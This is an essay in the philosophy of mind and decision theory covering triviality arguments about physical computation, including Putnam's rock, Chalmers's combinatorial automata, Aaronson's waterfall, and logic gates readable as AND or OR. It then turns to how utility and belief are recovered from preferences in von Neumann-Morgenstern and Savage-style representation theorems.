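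Putnam therefore claimed something weaker, that a system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with that input-output behaviour. If he was right, the theory that minds are programs turns into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only being disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists wanted to say that two systems could behave identically but differ mentally because their internal workings differ.

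Chalmers again finds that the construction covers only one run. A clock goes through the same states whatever inputs arrive, but the automaton's next state depends on its input. Relabelling the states doesn't help if two different combinations of state and input lead to the same physical state, because that state may have to stand for two different automaton states. He again repairs the argument, this time by adding an input memory, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs.

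Suppose a device keeps a list of everything that has happened to it. We label each possible list with the state a turnstile would be in after those events, so the empty list is "locked", "coin" is "unlocked", and "coin, push" is "locked". If someone pushes the device when it has any list labelled "unlocked", a push is added to the list, and the longer list is labelled "locked". So every counterfactual about the turnstile's internal states is true of the list. If the device also has the right outputs, letting people through at the right times, then it implements the turnstile. For automata with states that can't be reached from the starting state, we add a dial, as before.

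That result seems harmless for a turnstile, because anything that lets people through at the right times is more or less a turnstile. It is more worrying for two machines that Chalmers describes. The first outputs zero whatever number it receives. The second exhaustively tests whether the number is prime, but it also outputs zero at every step, including the last, whatever the result. The two machines behave identically, and almost anyone would say that only the second tests for primes. But we can attach an input memory and a dial to the first machine. A prime tester that receives 91 and tries each divisor in turn will be dividing by 7 at its sixth step, so we label the record "91, then six steps with no new number" as "dividing 91 by 7". Once we label every possible record this way, the first machine implements the prime tester, although no part of it divides anything.

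Chalmers admits that this is counterintuitive and that we seem to be stuck with it for automata of this kind. It also comes close to Putnam's conclusion about behaviourism, since two people disposed to behave in the same way would implement the same automata as long as each carried a video camera to record inputs and a dial in a pocket.

Chalmers adds another argument that leads to behaviourism, and this one doesn't need cameras. A theorem about automata implies that any two automata with the same input-output behaviour both implement a simpler third one with that behaviour. For the two machines above, the simpler one just outputs zero. It is plausible that if a simple automaton is enough to produce someone's behaviour, any additional structure is irrelevant detail. But then two people with the same behaviour would have minds because they implement the same simple automaton, so their minds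 would be the same. Chalmers thinks functionalists have to give up either the plausible principle or the idea that minds consist of automata of this kind, and he gives up the second.

### Machines with separate parts

The states of an ordinary automaton, whether "locked" or "dividing 91 by 7", have no internal structure, but a real computer or brain has many parts that affect one another. Chalmers's remedy is the combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of values, one for each part, written [*S*¹, *S*², …, *S*ⁿ]. A rule for each part gives its next value, which can depend on the inputs and the present values of all the parts but often depends on only a few of them. To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each part, and the regions must affect one another as the rules require for every combination of values and inputs.

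This requirement defeats the memory trick in its simple form. Imagine an automaton made of three lamps. One rule is that lamp 1 is on at the next step if exactly one of the other two is on now. Suppose we try to implement the automaton with three regions that each keep their own record of the inputs. If the records are *a*, *b* and *c*, an input *I* turns them into *aI*, *bI* and *cI*. Now compare two situations that differ only in region 2's record, so that lamp 2 is on in one and off in the other. The rule requires lamp 1 to be on next in one situation and off in the other. But region 1 then contains *aI* in both, and we can't label the same record both "on" and "off".

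The trick can work only if every region is sensitive to everything that was in the others. The simplest way to arrange this is for each region to copy all three records and add the input, so that [*a*, *b*, *c*] becomes [*abcI*, *abcI*, *abcI*]. Each new record then shows exactly which combination came before, and we can label it correctly. But the records become at least three times as long at every step. If we ignore the inputs themselves, a record that starts with length *L* has these lengths:

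- after 1 step, 3*L*
- after 2 steps, 9*L*
- after 10 steps, 59,049*L*
- after 100 steps, 3¹⁰⁰*L*, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times the original length.

A false implementation with *n* parts grows by a factor of *n* at each step, so one with a thousand parts would be a million times larger after two steps. Chalmers calculates that one complex enough to imitate a brain would reach the limits of the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life. He concludes that any physically possible system that implements a complex combinatorial automaton does so because its parts interact in the right way.

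This rules out minds in rocks, but one question Chalmers leaves open is what to do about the enormous false implementations, which are still logically possible. If it is only a law of nature that the right computation produces a mind, he thinks we can ignore them, because they never actually occur. But if computation is supposed to guarantee a mind by logic alone, the false implementations would have minds too. Chalmers would rather exclude them, and suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition instead of a vast collection of unrelated cases, but he says it isn't obvious how to spell this out.

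Anderson and Piccinini proposed a more definite condition in 2024, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Each physical state that stands for a computational state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as that computational state does. The rock in the sun fails this condition because its temperature shows whether it is in the first "0" or the second, while "0" alone does not. The condition seems to exclude Chalmers's false implementations as well, because a record that stands for "on" also contains the whole history of the machine. It restricts the mapping without mentioning anyone's interests, which is what Chalmers was looking for.

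Chalmers's other open question is whether it is too strict to require a separate region for each part. Some such rule is necessary, as the three lamps show. They have eight combinations of on and off, which we could treat as the eight states of an ordinary automaton. Without a rule about regions, we could then define "lamp 1 is on" as being in any of the four states in which it is on. Anything that implemented the ordinary automaton would automatically implement the three lamps, so the division into parts would add no requirement. But real computers break the rule. With virtual memory, a computer stores a value wherever there is free space and keeps a pointer to the location, so one component of the program has no fixed region. Chalmers suggests a definition in two stages, in which the computer would implement a more complicated automaton whose parts are the computer's fixed memory cells,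 and a purely mathematical relation would connect that automaton to the program.

Critics doubt that combinatorial-state automata are as general as Chalmers hoped, or as safe from the triviality arguments. Sprevak considers the Turing machine, an abstract computer whose head reads and changes data on a tape according to rules. Chalmers would translate this machine into a long list of parts, some for the tape and some for the head. Sprevak argues that the translation loses the distinction between data and control. The list may produce the same outputs, but cognitive scientists also want to know how a system gets from input to output. He concludes that Chalmers's account still fails to block the triviality arguments. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, suggests that finite combinatorial automata without inputs have trivial implementations much like those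 they were meant to avoid. Chalmers had offered such automata as a second way to describe the paralysed person. If Brown is right, Chalmers has to rely on his first answer, that the person's brain still has inputs. More demanding definitions don't automatically solve the problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a similar theorem for neural networks, which holds when the mapping is unrestricted.

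### Whether unused states matter

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, the computer scientist Mark Bishop (2002) argues that the rock is still a problem for anyone who thinks that running a program produces conscious experience. He claims that over a limited time, any open system goes through the states an automaton would go through on one particular input. He doesn't defend Putnam's claim that a rock implements a whole automaton.

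He begins with an example from Alan Turing, a wheel with three positions that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless a brake holds it. The wheel's next position depends on the brake, so a diagram of its behaviour has branches. But if the brake stays off for the whole run and the wheel starts in position 1, the only possible sequence is 1231231. Putnam's method can match that sequence to the states of a rock, or to the readings of a car's mileage counter. The complaint about reliability does not apply to the counter, because its own mechanism moves it from each number to the next.

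Bishop then imagines a robot that experiences red when it looks at a red square, supposedly because of the program it runs. A second robot gets the same sequence of states from a rock by Putnam's mapping. Both keep looking at a red square and reporting that it is red. According to Chalmers, only the program-driven robot has the right counterfactuals, so only it could have the experience. But we can gradually turn the first robot into the second by deleting the branches of the program that it doesn't use while looking at the square. If the first robot experiences red and the last doesn't, the experience must change at some point. Bishop finds it implausible that deleting an unused branch could affect what the robot experiences, and concludes that the two robots must be alike. *Dancing with Pixies* argues that if the program gives the robot experiences, then the same experiences are everywhere,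 like pixies in every object. Bishop thinks this is absurd and rejects the assumption about programs.

Chalmers replies that the second robot is insensitive to its input and runs like clockwork. Bishop answers with a robot whose camera has broken so that its memory always contains the image of a red square. This robot also reports red whatever is in front of it, but its program reads the same data as before, so its experience should be the same. The example is too weak for Bishop's argument, because the broken camera leaves all the program's branches in place. If someone loaded a blue square into the robot's memory, the robot would report blue. Chalmers can treat this case as he treats the paralysed person, by moving the boundary inward and counting the contents of the memory as the input.

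Chrisley (2006), in *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, questions the claim that a deletion makes no real difference. Physical explanations constantly refer to what would happen in other circumstances. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and its fragility depends on how its molecules are bonded now. In the same way, two robots that would behave differently in other circumstances must differ in some of their actual properties. Deleting a branch changes something in the robot's memory, even if the robot never reads that part of it. Chrisley also argues that if unused states could never matter, as Bishop's reasoning implies, computation couldn't explain anything, including why a computer produces the outputs it does.

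Chrisley seems to be right about computation. Suppose someone uses a calculator once, to add 2 and 2, and then throws it away. The calculator still differs from a card with "4" printed on it, because it would have added other numbers correctly. Being able to add is a disposition, which a machine can have without ever exercising it, and denying this changes what "adding" means.

Experience is a harder case, because most people would expect what someone feels at noon to depend on what is happening in the brain at noon, not on an idle connection. The philosopher Tim Maudlin had raised this problem in 1989, asking whether blocking an idle connection could change or remove an experience, and Chalmers acknowledged that it needed separate treatment. Chrisley accepts that, if computation explains consciousness, scientists will fail to find the physical basis of an experience if they consider only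 what the brain is doing at that moment and ignore what it is disposed to do. Bishop's argument therefore challenges the theory that programs produce experience, but it doesn't show that a rock runs programs.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, repeat the argument from Putnam's rock and conclude that computation is only a description that observers apply to physical processes. They think consciousness depends instead on how living things maintain themselves. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies, much as Chalmers does, that if someone changed a state of the rock that we had labelled as a thought, the rest of the rock wouldn't respond as the rest of the mind would. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) likewise identifies a computational state by its causal role in a mechanism rather than by an observer's label.

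Bishop and Nasuto object that, under theories of this kind, someone still has to choose the boundary of the system and decide which physical differences count as different states. Chalmers had already accepted part of this. Every system implements an automaton with only one state, most implement one with two, and a brain probably implements a great many, depending on which part of it we describe and in how much detail. Our purposes determine which of these automata we mention, but in his view the brain objectively implements each of them, and no one's choice makes a rock implement a complex one. He therefore suggests that a mind belongs to a system together with an automaton, so a single computer running two suitable programs at once would have two minds.

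## A waterfall that plays chess and a gate that computes two functions

Searle used a wall to make an argument similar to Putnam's about a rock. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he told an audience of philosophers that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because the movements of its molecules include a pattern with the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall runs every program, including any that the brain runs.

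Searle expected a stricter definition of computation to exclude the wall, perhaps by requiring causal links between the program's states, as Chalmers later did. But he thought a deeper problem would remain, because 0s and 1s are not physical features like mass and someone has to assign them. A computer is anything whose states we can treat as 0s and 1s, so the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn could suggest making one from pigeons trained to peck in the right way. Nobody suggests this for a carburettor, because it has to produce a certain physical effect. Searle concluded that although biologists could discover that the heart pumps blood, nobody could discover that the brain computes.

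This conclusion doesn't follow from the need for an assignment alone. People also assign numbers to rods when they measure length, but whether one rod is twice as long as another doesn't depend on the unit. Computation would be like length if we could rule out the arbitrary assignments and the remaining ones differed only in notation.

### The cost of translation

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considers a waterfall instead of a wall. Take three states the waterfall could start in, *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, which lead to *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃. To make the waterfall compute the function that turns 1 into 3, 2 into 1 and 3 into 2, we label the initial states 1, 2 and 3, and the final states 3, 1 and 2. For any rearrangement σ of the numbers from 1 to *n*, we can likewise label *s*ᵢ as *i* and *t*ᵢ as σ(*i*). This works as long as different initial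 states lead to different final ones, which they do if the laws of physics are reversible. The numbers can stand for anything, including chess positions and the moves to make in them. These labels cover every initial state on the list, whereas Putnam's covered only what the rock actually did, so the waterfall would also have produced the right output if it had started in a different state on the list.

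Suppose we try to play chess with the waterfall. We need a translator, a program that turns each chess position into an initial state of the water and the final state back into a move. But to write the part that produces the move, we need a way to work out which move each final state should stand for, and that means working out good moves.

Aaronson turns this into a test. If a program without the waterfall can play as well as the translator does with it, using about the same time and memory, then the waterfall contributed nothing to the chess. He conjectures that every program that uses the waterfall can be matched in this way. A laptop does contribute to the chess, because the translator only has to type in a position and read a move off the screen, and a program with only enough time and memory for that would play terribly on its own.

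The test also deals with Chalmers's machine that always outputs zero but counts as a prime tester once we label its records suitably. To apply those labels, a translator has to divide to work out whether a given record means "found a divisor" or "no divisor yet", so the translator is itself testing for primes.

Computer scientists had met a similar difficulty. Roughly speaking, they call a problem the hardest in its class if a program, the translator, can use a solution to it to solve every other problem in the class. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If the translator may take that many steps too, every problem in P counts as the hardest, because the translator can solve the other problem directly. One popular remedy is to give the translator very little working memory, about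 20 bits for an input a million symbols long. Aaronson concludes that calling a waterfall's flow equivalent to chess is meaningful only if the translator is too weak to solve either problem by itself.

Someone could still cheat by hiding the answers in the notation. Factoring numbers is trivial if we write every number as a product of primes, and reading off a chess move is trivial if we describe each state of the water by the move it stands for. Aaronson replies that every computational problem comes with a choice of notation, and that a notation only a chess player could produce changes the problem. This is a good answer about waterfalls, but we can't apply the test until someone has specified a task and a reasonable notation for it.

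A system passes if a translator that needs little computation could exist, even if nobody ever uses one, so a chess computer left running on an abandoned ship is still playing chess. In this sense the test is observer-independent, as Aaronson calls it. But people had already supplied the rules of chess and a way of writing down positions. Nobody has done this for a brain, and the test gives no way of choosing a task for one. We can only check proposed tasks one at a time, and some will pass for trivial reasons. Every waterfall, for example, solves the problem of what it will do next, with no translation. Wolpert and Korbel (2026), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, discuss how to measure the value of computation in naturally occurring computers, which might give a reason to prefer some tasks to others.

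It would also be strange if the difficulty of translation determined whether something had a mind, since the translator isn't part of the system. Aaronson considers a related argument about conversation. A table listing a reply to every possible conversation would not fit in the observable universe, so any real program that talks as well as a person must be far more compact. Some philosophers infer that such a program would need concepts and the ability to learn, and so would understand what it was saying. Aaronson finds the argument extremely interesting, but is reluctant to make efficiency a condition for consciousness.

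### Short mappings and matching information

Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, proposes ranking mappings by simplicity. He treats an interpretation as a pair of mappings. One assigns states of an abstract machine to states of the physical system, and the other assigns a physical intervention to each of the machine's inputs, such as dropping a metal disc into a slot for "coin". Counterfactuals about the machine must also correspond to true counterfactuals about the system. If several interpretations meet these conditions, the one with the shortest description is best.

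A short instruction can take a very long time to follow. "Try every continuation of the game and pick the best move" might take 10⁶⁰ steps, so a waterfall translator that used it would be simple but hopelessly slow. Millhouse's criterion in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018) compares the length of the interpretation with the length of a description of the abstract machine. This rules out the claim that the waterfall plays chess, because a translator that contains a whole chess program is about as long as the machine it is supposed to find in the water.

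David Joslin argued in 2006 that virtual memory, which Chalmers also had to accommodate, is a problem for mapping accounts because it seems to make the mapping from hardware to program very complicated. Millhouse replies that Joslin overstates the complication, because "follow the pointer" is a short rule wherever a value is stored. He also accepts Joslin's odder example of a harmless virus that moves from computer to computer, calculating digits of π on each one and taking them with it.

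The criterion yields a scale but doesn't specify where on it implementation ends. Millhouse considers ways of drawing that line but endorses none. Positions on the scale also depend on the language of the descriptions. Switching to another language can lengthen each description by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for long descriptions but could reverse the order of two short ones.

Anderson and Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation* appeals to information instead. Its condition of equal information, which excluded the rock warming in the sun, seems to exclude the waterfall too, because the waterfall's final states carry more information than the moves they stand for. The laws governing the waterfall are reversible, so its final state determines which position it started from, but the move "knight to f3" could be the answer to many positions.

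They also require a computation to be medium-independent, meaning we can describe it without mentioning what the machine is made of. Miłkowski objects in *Mapping robustly mechanisms out* that medium-independent properties exist at every scale, so the requirement seems redundant. If he is right, the information condition alone has to separate computers from everything else, and I doubt it can.

 An undamped pendulum seems to meet it for an automaton that alternates between two states, but few people would call a pendulum a computer.

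### One gate with two truth tables

*The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. Voltages from 0.2 to 0.7 count as low, and voltages from 1.0 to 1.5 count as high. The output is high only if both inputs are high. To get a truth table, we have to say whether low or high stands for 1.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
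|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high is 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high is 0, it computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave a similar example around 1950.

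The restrictions that exclude the wall don't help us choose between reading the gate as AND and reading it as OR. Both readings are correct for all four combinations of inputs, so both support counterfactuals. Swapping 0 and 1 hardly changes the length of the description, and it doesn't change how much information a state carries. Lewis's naturalness doesn't help either, unless high voltages are more natural than low ones. The cost test needs care, because AND is so simple that almost any translator could compute it without the gate. A translator that can convert only one wire at a time can't compute AND or OR by itself, but it can apply either labelling, so this test doesn't favour either reading.

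Logicians call two functions duals if exchanging 0 and 1 throughout turns one into the other. NOT is its own dual, since it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 under either labelling, so a NOT gate has only one reading. Fresco and colleagues show that functions with more inputs are more likely to have two readings. Exchanging 0 and 1 in the inputs pairs each row of a truth table with another row, and a function is its own dual only if the two rows in every pair have opposite outputs. Two of the four possible combinations of outputs for each pair meet this condition. One in four functions with two inputs, and so two pairs, is therefore its own dual, compared with 1 in 65,536 functions with five inputs and sixteen pairs.

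A simple rule converts the AND reading of the gate into the OR reading, so perhaps they are just two notations for what the gate does, like feet and yards. This is harder to maintain for a gate with three voltage ranges, which Fresco and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Oron Shagrir. Its output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. If low counts as 0 and high as 1, the gate computes OR when medium counts as 1 and AND when medium counts as 0. No rule converts one reading into the other, because each merges two voltage ranges that the other separates.

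Anderson and Piccinini's condition may exclude both of these readings. If medium counts as 1, a high output shows that both inputs were 1, but an output labeled only "1" could also mean that just one of them was. If both readings are excluded, the gate computes only a three-valued function. This solution isn't available for the gate with two voltage levels.

### What could settle the labelling

In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir describes a gate that computes OR if high voltage is read as 1 and AND if low voltage is. He connects it to a pair of pressure sensors and a robotic arm in two ways. In the first, pressing a sensor produces a high voltage, and the arm moves when either sensor is pressed. In the second, pressing a sensor produces a low voltage, and the arm moves only when both are pressed. It makes sense to explain the first arm's movements by OR and the second's by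 AND, although the gate is the same. Shagrir concludes that something outside the gate determines what it computes. He thinks this is what the voltages represent, so the gate computes OR if high voltages represent pressure.

The philosopher Frances Egan argued in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) that the computational structures in a brain are real but their content is only a gloss. If content determined which function a system computes, computation would be partly a gloss as well. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the two arms differ in their causes and effects, and that specifying how the gate responds to each voltage leaves nothing for content to determine.

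Egan seems to be right that we can explain the arms' movements without mentioning representation. But the wiring doesn't determine whether an arm computes AND or OR. We can also describe the first arm by saying that it stays still exactly when there is no pressure on the left sensor and none on the right. This is AND, with "no pressure" and "still" as 1. To call it OR, we have to count pressure and movement as 1 instead. Harbecke and Shagrir (2026) argue in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content* that because one physical state can realise several formalisms, the content of a thought can be causally relevant even if computation is insensitive to content.

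Other philosophers look to biological function or the environment to settle which computation a circuit performs. Suppose an animal's ancestors survived because a circuit made them flee whenever either eye detected a shadow. We can describe the same behaviour as staying put when the left eye and the right eye both detected no shadow. The first description suggests that the circuit's function is to compute OR, and the second that it is to compute AND. Natural selection favoured both equally, so it gives us no reason to choose between them. Biological function is more useful for the gate with three ranges, because fleeing at any shadow and fleeing only at a dark one are different behaviours, and an animal could evolve them for different reasons.

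A neurone in the locust shows how much context can contribute to what a physical system computes. It fires faster as an object approaches, peaking when the object's image reaches a certain size on the retina, which typically makes the locust escape. In one region of the neurone, a signal for how fast the image is growing merges with a signal for its size. The region adds these quantities if its voltages stand for them directly, but multiplies them if the voltages stand for their logarithms, because log *x* + log *y* = log *xy*. With powers of ten, for example, 2 + 3 = 5 represents 100 × 1,000 = 100,000.

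Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues found that sums didn't fit the neurone's recorded firing. The neurone compresses one signal logarithmically before the signals merge and roughly exponentiates the result afterwards, which is evidence that the neurone as a whole multiplies. Fresco and colleagues think that the surrounding parts select multiplication, and could have done so for millennia before anyone labelled anything. But on their view the region where the signals merge still supports both functions, and a different visual task might use addition. If the surrounding parts can also be read in two ways, the same problem arises for them. Fresco and colleagues accept that scientists may sometimes be able to say what one part computes only relative to what its surroundings compute.

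Another option is to say that the gate computes only what the two labellings share. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst identifies computations by physical properties such as specific voltages, so the gate has only one table. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions, as would two electrical gates that work at different voltages. A more abstract version avoids this problem by saying that one of the two values appears at the output only if it appears at both inputs, which can also be true of water pressures. Under this description, an isolated AND gate is no different from an isolated OR gate. In a computer that contains both, they still differ, because swapping 0 and 1 everywhere turns the AND gate into an OR gate and the OR gate into an AND gate.

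Fresco and colleagues complain that "it computes either AND or OR" is too uninformative for scientists, who might have stopped studying the locust too early if they had accepted that description. That is a good reason to investigate what surrounds a neurone, but it doesn't show that an isolated gate computes anything more specific.

They themselves are willing to say that a box that sums voltages both adds and multiplies. They speculate, without offering evidence, that brains save resources by using one structure for several computations. Chalmers could also accept both functions, since he thinks a brain implements many automata at once. Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, instead hold that such a system potentially computes several functions, and that there is no fact of the matter about which one it is actually computing. The difference hardly matters for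 a gate. But if minds are computations, a brain that can be read as performing two computations might have two minds on the first view. On the second, there might be no fact about which mind it has.

Curtis-Trudel argues that a system has a single computational identity once we fix a labelling scheme, and different identities under different schemes. *Computation in Context* (2024) adds that there can be non-arbitrary reasons to use a particular scheme. This position is much like Reichenbach's on geometry. On this view Searle is partly right, because the gate's own physics doesn't determine which voltage is 1. But swapping 0 and 1 will never make a wall run WordStar, because that would take a mapping that does the word processing itself.

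## A person's choices and the utility function behind them

The physics of a logic gate leaves open which voltage counts as 1. When we assign utilities to a person's preferences, a theorem tells us exactly how much stays open. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. The conditions apply to lotteries, which yield outcomes with stated probabilities:

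1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: someone who prefers a first lottery to a second, and the second to a third, also prefers the first to the third.
3. Continuity: if one outcome lies between a better and a worse one, then some chance of the better one, with the worse one otherwise, is exactly as good as the middle one.
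4. Independence: if we replace one of a lottery's prizes with something the person likes equally well, the lottery stays as good as it was, and a better replacement improves it.

Suppose Nadia ranks a concert above a film, a film above dinner with her cousins, and dinner above an evening at home. We give the concert a utility of 1 and the evening at home a utility of 0. We then offer her a choice between the film and a lottery ticket that gives her the concert with some probability and an evening at home otherwise. She takes the ticket if the chance of the concert is 90%, takes the film if it is 50%, and is indifferent at 70%, so the film has a utility of 0.7. If she is indifferent between dinner and a ticket with a 40% chance of the concert, dinner has a utility of 0.4.

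We can use these numbers to predict choices that we haven't asked her about. Take a coin toss that gives her the concert on heads and dinner on tails. Dinner is as good to her as a 40% chance of the concert, so by independence we can replace dinner with that chance. The toss then gives her the concert with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and otherwise an evening at home. The expected utility of the toss is also 0.7. She has already told us that this gamble is as good as the film, so she should find the toss as good as the film too. If she prefers the film, no assignment of utilities fits her preferences.

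The theorem determines Nadia's utilities except for the zero point and the unit. We could multiply them by 50 and add 10, which gives 60, 45, 30 and 10, without changing her ranking of lotteries. The film has 1.75 times the utility of dinner on the first scale and 1.5 times on the second, so that ratio means nothing. But the step from dinner to the film equals the step from the film to the concert on both scales. Utility is therefore like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, whereas length has a fixed zero and only its unit is free. Because each person's utility scale has its own zero and unit, we can't use the theorem to compare Nadia's utilities with her cousin's.

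### Describing a chooser and explaining one

The fact that utilities can describe Nadia's preferences doesn't mean that anything in her corresponds to them. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg, 2011) gives the example of a bank machine, which we can represent as a human teller with a tireless work ethic even though it isn't one.

Their other example is Sherlock Holmes. Suppose that he maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences somehow stay the same. He is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and desires, because its only input is his preferences. One might object that nobody could be in such a state, but Meacham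 and Weisberg answer that this objection adds an assumption about how minds produce preferences that isn't part of the theorem.

They then ask what kind of assumption it could be. If it is a claim about human psychology, the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people reliably violate independence. A typical subject prefers a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so independence requires someone who prefers the certain 3,000 to also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000.

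If the assumption is instead a definition, and "utility" just means whatever number the theorem assigns, then people who violate the axioms have no utilities. Those who satisfy them maximise expected utility by definition, so there is no point in advising them to do it. Meacham and Weisberg prefer to treat degrees of belief and desire as ordinary psychological notions that need more empirical work. This seems right for people, who have plenty of psychology to study besides their choices, but it helps less with a system whose inner workings nobody understands.

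### A second set of beliefs behind the same choices

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, the probabilities are given. Outside a casino, people have to rely on their own estimates, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to recover these estimates, as well as utilities, from preferences. If Nadia would rather bet on rain than on her team scoring, for the same prize, she must think rain is more likely than a goal. If her preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, only one set of probabilities makes her an expected utility maximiser.

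But expected utility is only one rule for combining beliefs with desires. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, provided that we change the rule as well. Suppose Nadia's probability *p* for rain tomorrow is 0.3. Replace every probability with *b* = 9*p* + 1:

| | Rain | Dry | Certainty |
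|---|---|---|---|
| Probability *p* | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Alternative measure *b* | 3.7 | 7.3 | 10 |

The values of *b* for rain and dry weather add up to 11, but one or the other is certain to happen, and certainty gets 10. So *b* is not a probability on any scale. The new rule is to multiply the utility in each kind of weather by *b*, subtract that utility from the product, and add up the results. Suppose a picnic has a utility of 10 if it is dry and 0 if it rains, and a museum has a utility of 6 in any weather.

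- Picnic: (7.3 × 10 − 10) + (3.7 × 0 − 0) = 63
- Museum: (7.3 × 6 − 6) + (3.7 × 6 − 6) = 54

The expected utilities are 7 and 6, so the new rule has multiplied both by nine. Because *b* − 1 is always 9*p*, it does the same to every option and never changes which one scores highest. We can't tell from Nadia's choices whether she has probabilities and maximises expected utility, or has values of *b* and follows the new rule.

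Zynda suggested that we count as real only what all such representations have in common. He took this to be an order, such as Nadia thinking dry weather is more likely than rain. Meacham and Weisberg object that an order leaves out too much. It doesn't let us say that she thinks dry weather is much more likely, or that she is more confident of it than her cousin is. They point out that people can choose without thinking between staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 and staking it on a certain politician being an alien, but take longer to choose between bets on two politicians. The natural explanation is that the degrees of belief are closer together in the second case.

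Someone who thinks that only comparisons are real can recover some of this. Stefánsson (2016) defends the view that comparative beliefs are psychologically real and numerical ones are not. In *On the ratio challenge for Comparativism*, Stefánsson (2017) argues that at least some versions of this view can make sense of being "twice as confident". One way is to imagine a raffle with 100 tickets that Nadia considers equally likely to win. If she is exactly as confident of rain as she is that one of the first 30 tickets will win, and exactly as confident of a goal as she is that one of the first 15 will win, then she is twice as confident of rain as of a goal. The tickets work like the identical short rods used to measure length. But the method requires her to have definite views about many raffles.

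*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* develops another reply that a realist about beliefs can give to Zynda. A surveyor who records squared lengths needs a different rule for combining them, but adding metres is still meaningful. Similarly, *b* is another notation for the belief that *p* represents, with the rule rewritten to suit. The belief can have more structure than an order even if the two notations express that structure differently.

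The paper holds that two representations can yield the same preferences and still differ in more than notation. In a third account of Nadia, she thinks rain has a probability of 0.6, but whatever happens in the rain matters half as much to her, and whatever happens in dry weather matters 1.75 times as much. The picnic is then worth 0.4 × 17.5 = 7 and the museum 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10.5 = 6, as before. A change is merely notational only if it translates beliefs and utilities separately, number by number. This change can't do that, because the museum's 6 has to become both 3 and 10.5. The realist concludes that this is a different state of mind, in which Nadia expects rain and cares less about what happens when it rains. For someone who thinks that beliefs and utilities only summarise preferences, all three accounts are equivalent.

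The realist reply resolves Zynda's example but raises a more troubling one. Nadia's choices among picnics and museums fit both her first and third states of mind, even though the two differ in what she expects tomorrow. To find out which state she is in, we would need evidence beyond her choices, such as whether she is surprised when it rains. Such evidence should exist for a person because, as Meacham and Weisberg note, beliefs are connected to perception, memory and emotion as well as to preference.

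### The last apple

All this assumes that we know what Nadia's options are. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who takes an apple when two are left in the bowl but declines when there is only one. If the outcomes are "apple" and "no apple", the guest prefers the first on one occasion and the second on the other, and no utility function over those outcomes fits both choices. We can make the choices consistent by treating "taking the last apple" as a separate outcome. The guest then ranks taking an apple when others remain first, no apple second, and taking the last apple third. Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. For example, the same guest might happily eat the last apple if the host put it on the guest's plate.

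Mamou (2020), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives a version in which the preferences are circular. You and a friend are sharing two pieces of fruit, and you choose first. You take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples, you politely take the small one. The preferences are no longer circular if the description of the outcome mentions politeness.

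Redescribing the outcomes can remove any violation of transitivity, which is a problem because transitivity then rules out no pattern of choices. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes an investor called Herb who cares only about his returns. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen. These preferences seem plainly irrational, but they become transitive if we treat "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes. Herb can then rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom, with Renault and Volkswagen in between.

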